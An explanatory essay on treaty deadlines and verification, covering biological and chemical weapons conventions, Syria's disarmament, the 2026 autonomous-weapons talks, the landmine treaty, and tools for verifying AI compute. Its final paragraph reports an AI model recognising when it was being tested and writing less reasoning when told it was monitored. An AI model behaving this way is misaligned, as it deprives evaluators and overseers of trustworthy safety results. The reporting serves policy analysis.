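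Those talks followed a special conference in September 1994 that agreed on a mandate to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The parties later asked the negotiators to finish before the review conference of late 2001. By the spring of that year the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft, under which states would declare certain facilities, receive visits to them and accept investigations of suspected violations.

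In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that the visits would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheater. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe here, because inspectors can learn a lot from a legitimate laboratory and still be unable to rule out illegitimate work. At the review conference in December, the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate. Delegates suspended the meeting for a year when it was, in the words of an Acronym Institute headline, "on edge of collapse".

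### The working group in 2026

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda. In 2022 they set up a working group whose mandate includes "possible legally binding measures", according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. They encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the convention entered into force. The group missed that date, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that its December session had closed without a final report.

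By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group may be further from success than this figure suggests, because the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the group can adopt the report only by consensus. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates also disagree over whether the bodies they want to create should work by consensus.

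The draft would set up two such bodies, one to review advances in science and the other to help countries, especially developing ones, use biology for peaceful purposes. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other, because governments that care mainly about one body don't want the other to get ahead. The section on verification mostly lists topics for later discussion, so even if the report succeeds, it won't lead to inspections soon.

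The group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, observed that negotiators make final compromises only when time is very short, but that other talks have failed because too much was left for the last days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that people had recently used AI to design viruses not seen in nature, and he wanted the 2027 conference to put some of the measures into effect because the next one is not until 2032.

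### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, a much easier condition to meet than the test ban's requirement that 44 named countries ratify. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The US Senate consented to ratification five days before that date. If the United States had stayed outside, its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions and its government would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate. In this case the deadline put pressure on a reluctant Senate, probably because the Senate could not postpone it.

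The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each party has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has, their exact location and quantity, and the plants where it has made such weapons since 1946. It must also submit a plan for destroying them. It must then give inspectors immediate access to the declared sites to check the inventory.

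From then on, inspectors can visit a storage site with 48 hours' notice, timing their visits so that the host cannot predict them. They may enter every part of the site, count what they like and tag munitions for sampling. A state can move the weapons only to a destruction plant, where inspectors check each shipment on arrival and have access throughout the active phase of destruction. The OPCW also inspects civilian factories that handle chemicals with possible military uses.

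Routine inspections cover only what states have declared. For everything else, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory. The other state can't refuse, although the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government whose challenge found nothing would be embarrassed and might face one in return.

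Destruction proceeds in stages, counted from the treaty's entry into force. For the most dangerous category of weapons, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas, the minimum was:

| Years after entry into force | Date | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2000 | 1% |
| 5 | April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 | April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 | April 2007 | 100% |

The first stage works like the pilot in the earlier example. A state that destroyed 1% of its stock and then discovered that its rival was cheating would still have the other 99%. The treaty includes building confidence early and gaining experience gradually among its reasons for this order. It also refers to "levelling out". Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both had destroyed 45%, they would have had 22,000 and 15,400 tonnes left, and the difference between them would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes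 to 6,600. As long as both states keep to the schedule, the one with fewer weapons never has to disarm while the other's lead grows.

### How the deadlines passed

States did not keep to the schedule. Russia took until 2003 to destroy the first 1% of its stockpile. A year after the deadline for destroying all chemical weapons, states had destroyed only 37% of the declared agents, according to The Daily Star's *New deadline set to rid world of chemical weapons*.

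The treaty allowed some delay. A state could ask for more time at an intermediate stage, but its final deadline stayed the same. To postpone the final deadline, it had to apply by April 2006 with reasons and a detailed plan. The conference of all the parties could grant only the minimum extension necessary, and none beyond 29 April 2012. During the extension, the state had to report its progress every 90 days.

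Most of the tonnages and deadlines below come from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

| State | Declared stock, in tonnes | Last deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 (estimate) | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 (estimate) | April 2009 | March 2009 |
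| Russia | about 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| Libya | about 1,400 | April 2012 | 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

The estimates for South Korea and India are probably too high, because the column adds up to more than the official total. OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed under its supervision by the time the last American munition was destroyed. The United States finished more than 16 years after the original deadline and 11 years after the extended one.

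The delays had ordinary causes. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and relied partly on foreign aid to build its destruction plants. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and the law restricted moving the weapons to other states. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90% of its stock and Russia had destroyed 60%.

By then everyone knew that both would miss the 2012 deadline, and the treaty did not allow another extension. The parties could have amended the treaty, but a single negative vote can defeat an amendment. They could also have restricted the rights of the two largest possessors or referred them to the United Nations. Instead, in December 2011 they voted 101 to 1 to leave the deadline in place without declaring anyone in violation. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* called the vote overwhelming.

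The OPCW decision *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required each state that missed the deadline to set its own completion date and report its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council. Inspectors continued to verify the destruction of the weapons, the conference reviewed progress every year, and delegations visited the plants and met officials. The United States set September 2023 as its completion date and finished in July of that year.

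Iran cast the only vote against. It wanted the parties to recognise the delays as non-compliance, report them to the United Nations and set a very short time limit. It had a good legal case, and *Train Wreck*, a 2013 article by the American law professor David Koplow, treats the US delay as a violation. The parties might have been harsher with a smaller state. But they could be lenient because inspectors had counted the remaining weapons and could see the number falling. Under the biological convention, nobody could have told whether a state was late or cheating.

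### Syria's nine months

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government, but on 14 September it instead agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention the same day. The convention's original ten-year deadline for destroying chemical weapons had long passed. For countries that join after that deadline, the treaty requires destruction "as soon as possible" and leaves the schedule to the Executive Council.

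On 27 September the council gave Syria until 1 November to destroy its production equipment and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate everything else. Syria met the first deadline but then missed several for moving chemicals to the port of Latakia. The last of about 1,300 declared tonnes left the country on 23 June 2014. A converted American cargo ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea by August, and destroying the rest elsewhere took until January 2016. Removing that much during a civil war was difficult, and the threat of force and pressure from Russia, Syria's ally, did a lot to make it possible.

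But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists began to question it in 2014, and Syria amended it many times without resolving their doubts. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors return, and the OPCW suspected that more than a hundred sites had been involved in the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

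Short deadlines may have made this worse, because inspectors had to concentrate on removing the chemicals Syria had declared before they could investigate what it had left out. But waiting for a complete declaration would have left a government that had just used sarin with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW was probably right to accept an incomplete list, as long as everyone understood that it was incomplete.

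### Inspectors, or weapons that armies didn't want

The biological and chemical weapons conventions only partly support the conclusion that dates work when inspectors exist. The biological convention had a date but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ignored the ban for well over a decade. The chemical convention had both, and every declared stockpile has been destroyed. But the large possessors missed their deadlines despite the inspections, and inspectors verified only what states had declared. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, which Russia denied.

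Some of the difference between the two treaties also comes from the weapons themselves. A chemical arsenal consists of thousands of tonnes of liquid and shells, which inspectors can count, while a biological programme can regrow its stock in weeks from a few vials. If the 1972 convention had included the chemical treaty's inspections, cheating would have been riskier, but the Soviet Union could still have burned its stocks in front of inspectors and kept the cultures.

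Another explanation is that chemical weapons were easy to give up because armies had little use for them. Masks and protective suits had made gas much less effective against well-equipped troops, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty's dates therefore gave the United States a schedule for destruction it had already decided on.

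This explains the behaviour of the large powers well, but that of other countries less well. Syria saw its arsenal as a counterweight to Israel and then used it against its own people. Egypt has long refused to join until Israel gives up its nuclear weapons, which would make no sense if chemical weapons were worthless. Governments in 1969 considered biological weapons too impractical to need inspection. The Soviet Union disagreed and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders suspected that the Americans were secretly doing the same.

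The two explanations fit together fairly well. Low military value helps explain why the large powers accepted inspection and why they stayed calm when the deadlines passed. Inspection gave them evidence that the others were disarming, which nobody had under the biological convention. A treaty limiting advanced AI could not count on the same lack of interest, because armies and companies want more AI every year. It would therefore depend more on inspecting data centres, including any that a government had failed to declare.

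## Autonomous weapons and the treaty deadline of 2026

Large armies want autonomous weapons much more than they wanted poison gas by the 1990s, yet the campaign to restrict these weapons has had a target date for a treaty since July 2023. In the policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would regulate all others. Three months later, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, issued a joint appeal that also asked states to finish negotiations by 2026.

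### How the talks reached 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the agreement behind the Geneva conference, adopted in 1980. The convention is mostly procedure, and the limits on weapons are in protocols that each party can accept or decline. Campaigners take some hope from the 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them widely.

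Governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 governments agreed on eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force. At the review conference of December 2021, the ICRC and campaigners wanted treaty negotiations to begin, but states agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

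In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more precise job of formulating the elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the 2026 review conference. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the sessions went on. Like the ICRC's proposal, it had two tiers. States would not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. For other autonomous weapons, they would set limits on things such as the types of target and where and for how long the weapon operates.

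Governments found it hardest to agree on how to word the human role. Many wanted the text to require human control over attacks. The United States preferred the term "human judgment", which a commander can exercise when launching a weapon, perhaps hours before it strikes.

The group's final session ended in early September 2026. OECD's *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2026) reported on 4 September that the two countries had stalled the talks. A day later, OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported a consensus and complaints from human rights groups that the document weakened protections for civilians. Both are AI-generated summaries of press coverage, but later statements support the second. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*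 (2026) quotes Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, as saying states had agreed on elements for a future instrument. Nakamitsu called the report a floor to build on.

Supporters of a treaty had large majorities in New York, where no state has a veto. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first resolution, which asked Guterres for a report, received 164 votes in favour. The second, which added consultations in New York, received 161. In 2025, 156 states asked the expert group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in A News.

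Support was therefore no wider in 2026 than three years earlier, although states were voting for a more demanding request. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but under Trump it joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in voting against the 2025 one. That autumn it also opposed two broader resolutions, one on military AI and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. These passed by 166 to 5 and 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

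### Positions before the conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the review conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

The number of governments that supported them depends on what is counted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, reported that more than 70 had said they were willing to start negotiating in November. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that at least 50, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted a strict timetable. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 favoured binding rules within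 a short time. All three figures are well below the 163 votes in New York, where a government can support negotiations in general without committing to a forum or a timetable.

The supporters mainly argue that these weapons cannot judge context. According to IBTimes UK, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the risk of a weapon misidentifying its target is "incredibly high". Campaigners add that rules will be much harder to agree on once armies depend on the weapons.

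The United States wanted non-binding guidelines instead, and its plan allowed five years to write them, until about the next review conference. American officials have long argued that the laws of war already apply to every weapon and that better sensors and software could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. The Trump administration also has a more direct reason for avoiding binding rules, because its 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

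Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.

China's position is less clear, and Reuters did not name it among the opponents. Since 2018 China has said that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that change their own behaviour by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on these terms and keep nearly every weapon it is likely to build.

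Governments that would like some limits also worry about being the only ones to observe them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (quoted in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). The Netherlands could restrict its own forces and then face an enemy that had not done the same.

### Five days and one word

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. Russia demanded that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, wait until the end of the session to speak. No other state supported this, IBTimes UK reported, but under the consensus rule Russia alone could block the agenda. Delegates then held most of the week's talks informally and in private.

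The fullest account of the last night of the talks is HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an aggregator's version of an AFP report. A draft seen by AFP would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mostly have set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules where appropriate. One diplomat said that a single delegation was still actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were sheltering behind Russia.

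The talks ran past their Friday deadline, and the delegates had to move to a smaller room because technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. By then negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, having spent hours on a few words.

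The most important of those words was "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries objected to it and the conference settled on "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to elaborate an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

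### Breakthrough or failure

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, although she accepted that one could take a pessimistic view of the outcome. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which welcomed a "significant step forward", alongside a much less enthusiastic Swiss news report.

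The organisations that had asked for a treaty criticised the result. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said states had only put the matter off for two more years. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, similarly reported the result as a failure to deliver binding rules and a delay until 2028.

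These people all agree on what states decided, but Nakamitsu and Thöni compare it with the previous mandate, which let the group work only on "elements" of an instrument, while the campaigners compare it with the treaty Guterres had asked for.

The hopeful view has a precedent. In December 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded shells and bombs without first deciding whether it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But in 2007 they began work on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, and those talks failed after four years. The main military powers found the rules on unexploded shells fairly easy to accept because these dealt largely with cleaning up after a war. Limits on autonomous weapons, like limits on cluster munitions, would affect how those powers fight, so the cluster munitions talks are the closer comparison.

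Thöni told AFP that he wants the group to establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate, the same two categories that the rolling text had used. Every party will again have a veto at the end of the two years, so the question of legal force will go back to the governments that refused to settle it in November.

Because 128 states agreed on a task and a date, the talks did not collapse. But they missed Guterres's deadline on either reading of it, since states neither concluded a treaty nor formally opened negotiations on one. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which is a fair assessment.

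### The landmine treaty

After the failure of 2021, Amnesty International UK compared the situation to the one that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, in which a few military powers were blocking a majority. The landmine negotiations also began in the CCW. In May 1996 its parties finished revising their protocol on mines, requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable and many of them to self-destruct after a time, but they did not ban them.

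In October 1996 about 50 governments that favoured a ban on anti-personnel landmines met in Ottawa. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria had a draft, but governments had not yet negotiated a text. They worked on the draft at a series of meetings over the following year. To participate fully in the final conference in Oslo, a government first had to endorse the aim of a total ban.

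The Oslo conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States had at first preferred talks in the Conference on Disarmament. It joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay of the main obligations. The other governments refused, and the Americans withdrew their proposals. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, but not the United States, Russia or China.

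| | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | Canada, in October 1996 | The UN Secretary-General, in July 2023 |
| Time allowed | 14 months | About three and a half years |
| Who took part | States that supported a ban | All CCW parties |
| How they decided | By two-thirds vote if necessary | By consensus |
| Result at the deadline | A treaty without the main military powers | A two-year mandate that includes them |

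Canada's deadline was no more enforceable than Guterres's, but it could work because the governments that wanted a treaty could finish one without anyone else's permission. A government that disliked the text could stay away but could not block it. The drawback was that the treaty left out the countries with the largest stocks of mines.

The treaty entered into force in March 1999, after 40 ratifications. Once bound, each party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land, and it can ask to extend the clearance deadline. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Most parties met the four-year deadline, though Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed it in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010. Clearance has gone more slowly. More than 30 countries have finished, while many others have had repeated extensions. The parties mostly report on themselves, and the treaty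 has no inspectorate.

The Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines also seems to have affected countries that never joined. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and most of the countries that once made them stopped. The United States did not use them on any scale for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused, since Congress had halted American exports in 1992, four years before the Ottawa meeting. But Russia has laid mines in enormous numbers in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden agreed to supply American ones to the Ukrainian army.

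Then members began to leave. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal, citing the growing military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland, which had destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty, also decided to leave. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending its participation, although the treaty does not provide for suspension, and under its terms a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

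About 160 countries remain in the mine ban treaty. But the five that left are among those most likely to face an enemy that uses mines freely, which is what sceptics expect when a treaty leaves out the strongest armies. The treaty's defenders can answer that it held for a quarter of a century and that the mines its members destroyed will never injure anyone. Both arguments apply to autonomous weapons, but the sceptics' probably matters more, because armies value these weapons more than they valued mines in 1997. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave out several of the countries doing most to develop them. It could still restrain arms manufacturers in France, Germany and Italy if those governments, which want a timetable, were also willing to sign without the Americans.

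Taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly is a less drastic way around the consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with the United States in favor. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly and regional meetings in Latin America and Africa as places where supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are already gathering. But they do not yet have a finished text to put to a vote, as the arms trade negotiators did.

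### What the deadline changed

With a 2026 deadline, supporters had a conference to prepare for. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 states signed statements calling for negotiations to start in November. The expert group adopted its report in time. Guterres's date doesn't fully explain this progress, because the group's mandate already required a report to the conference. CCW review conferences also meet only every five years, so governments would have felt some pressure to decide in 2026 even if he had never named that year.

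The deadline did not change the position of the states that mattered most. Nothing would happen to Russia if the year ended without a treaty, and the United States moved further away from the idea between 2024 and 2026. An opponent only had to wait, as with the deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves. The deadline may even have helped Russia in the final hours, when everyone else feared leaving without a result and Russia apparently did not.

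The date may also have delayed a separate treaty conference outside the CCW, the route that produced the landmine treaty. In 2021 Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister were calling for new law, and Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the collapse of that year's talks as the best opportunity in years for effective action. No separate conference followed. Once Guterres had named 2026, governments that were tired of the CCW had a respectable reason to give it one more chance, though they also had others, such as wanting to keep the major powers in the talks. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters in November that states should be prepared to consider a new process, but the new date of 2028 gives governments the same reason to postpone one.

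There is little evidence that the goal of a binding treaty delayed smaller steps. If it had, non-binding agreements on military AI should have been doing well elsewhere. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a political declaration on responsible military AI, and the United States and China both declined. The declaration was not a treaty and set no deadline, so opposition to binding law cannot explain the refusals. The broad understanding between Trump and Xi on a human role in military decisions came nine months later, during the Geneva conference, and did not lead to a stronger mandate there.

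The goal of a treaty did shape the November compromise in one respect. The American proposal would have settled on guidelines from the start, while the final text leaves open the possibility of a binding protocol. That possibility, however, may make cautious governments fight over every technical definition, since any of them could later become law.

### Can anyone verify autonomy?

People disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone. Experts say there is no evidence yet that such weapons are in use, according to a DPA report cited by IBTimes UK. Stop Killer Robots says armies have already tested or deployed them, including in Ukraine. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but nobody has publicly established whether a human chose the targets.

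Autonomy is hard to inspect because it is mostly software. In a few hours, an update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets, and an inspector who saw it before and after would notice no difference. Several air defence systems already have both a manual and an automatic mode. Counting weapons and watching them being destroyed worked for missiles and mustard gas shells, but these methods would establish only how many drones a state has.

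Wreckage can reveal more. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer of the kind used for image recognition in a Russian V2U drone. Such a find shows what a drone could do but doesn't prove how it picked its last target. Radio conditions may help establish that. If jamming had cut every link to a drone several minutes before it turned towards a moving vehicle, a remote pilot could hardly have chosen the vehicle. But a human might have marked it before the link failed, which many proposals would permit.

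The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more systematic method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Every armed system would record each attack, including the data its operator saw and the operator's decision to fire. The state would keep this record secret, but would compute a hash from it (a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record) and deposit the hash outside its own control. If another state later questioned the attack, the first state would hand over the record. Inspectors would recompute the hash, and a match would show that nobody had altered the record since the state deposited the original hash.

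Random checks could make such a system quite powerful. Suppose that a state has carried out many thousands of drone strikes and that in 2% of them no human chose the target. If inspectors examine 100 strikes at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the share is only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, so this method detects common practices better than rare ones.

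Verifying human control also depends on honest records. A state could leave out some strikes or have a soldier press a button for targets that the software had already chosen. A soldier who approves eighty targets an hour technically complies with a rule requiring human control, but has about 45 seconds for each. No army would let a foreign inspector read its strike records during a war, so the checks would probably come afterwards, if at all.

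Supporters of a treaty reply that states have rarely waited for a means of verification before agreeing on humanitarian law. Armies have broadly respected the ban on blinding lasers, though it has no inspectors. Campaigners also want to ban weapons that target people. Investigators could sometimes recognise a large-scale violation from the victims and the recovered drones, as they do with landmines. Rules on use are easier to check than rules on development, because checking development would require access to an army's software.

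How much verification a state needs depends on what it would lose if an enemy cheated. In 1963 the Kennedy administration accepted a test ban although it could not rule out secret Soviet violations, because it judged that they would not alter the military balance. A government could reason similarly about a ban on drones that hunt individual people, if its own forces can manage without them. It would be much less willing to risk cheating on a rule that made its air defences wait for a human while the enemy's reacted in a fraction of a second. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told the September forum described by the Future of Life Institute that states need an assurance that restraint will not undermine their security. Nobody has yet offered a convincing assurance for defence against fast missiles or swarms of drones, which is a good reason for the expert group to deal with those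 systems separately from weapons that target people.

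## What can be verified about AI development, and how soon

Training the most capable AI models is easier to observe than a drone's autonomy, because a government that can't read its rival's software may still be able to find the chips needed for the training.

What a government needs to verify depends on what its rival promised. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that verification could cover, including the properties of a training run, the amount of compute, and the safety tests a developer applied and their results. Some are much easier to check than others. Two governments can agree on how to count chips, but nobody has a test that proves a model safe. Inspectors therefore couldn't verify a promise to train only safe models, however much access they had.

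In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divided verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that developers use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody has enough undeclared chips to break the rules elsewhere. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. But many of the technologies don't exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined cheat.

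This table lists the main tools, roughly in order of readiness.

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are doing | Very little | In use |
| Chip sales records | Who bought the chips | Smuggled chips and people who rent chips remotely | Customers and order sizes | Partly in use |
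| Declarations | The owner's account of its sites and chips | Anything the owner leaves out | Locations and capacity | Needs only an agreement |
| Inspectors and evaluators on site | Whether chips and safety practices match the claims | Undeclared sites | Possibly models, code and training methods | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that a willing witness knows about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the witness reports | Ready to start |
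| Checks of training records | False claims about a training run | Runs on hidden chips | Models and data, unless the check is confidential | Needs research and trusted hardware |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has computed | Older chips and hacked ones | Little, if the features work | Furthest away |

### Finding the chips

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of this size gets rid of its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

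The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which a computer program found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also think a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried hard enough.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops don't. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally flat consumption. The inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a government hiding a data centre could order the company to refuse.

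Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. If governments had started tracking chips ten years ago, they would have far fewer untraced chips to find now.

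Sales records don't show where a chip goes after it reaches the first buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The method doesn't show what the chip is being used for. It would be new to export enforcement, but it could use existing technology.

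The next measure is declarations, which would cover most existing chips when an agreement began. As with missiles and chemical weapons, their value depends on the chance that someone would notice an omission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a global "Compute Pause Button" that would combine technical controls, chip tracing and regulation to stop dangerously large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten later compared eight plans for controlling compute, including this one, and found that they focused more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. But as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips gets harder faster than any other part of the problem.

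### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could start work soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. Remote video tours, in which an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera, would be cheaper. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception, was not yet feasible, according to the researchers who described it.

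Counting racks of chips reveals little about the models running on them. An evaluator with an employee's access learns much more, possibly including the code and training methods that a rival would most like to steal. An American company can give that access to evaluators it has chosen, but it would be very unlikely to give it to evaluators sent by the Chinese government. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

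Access also doesn't guarantee reliable test results. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. An inspector in the same position could confirm that a developer had carried out the required tests, but not that the results were reliable.

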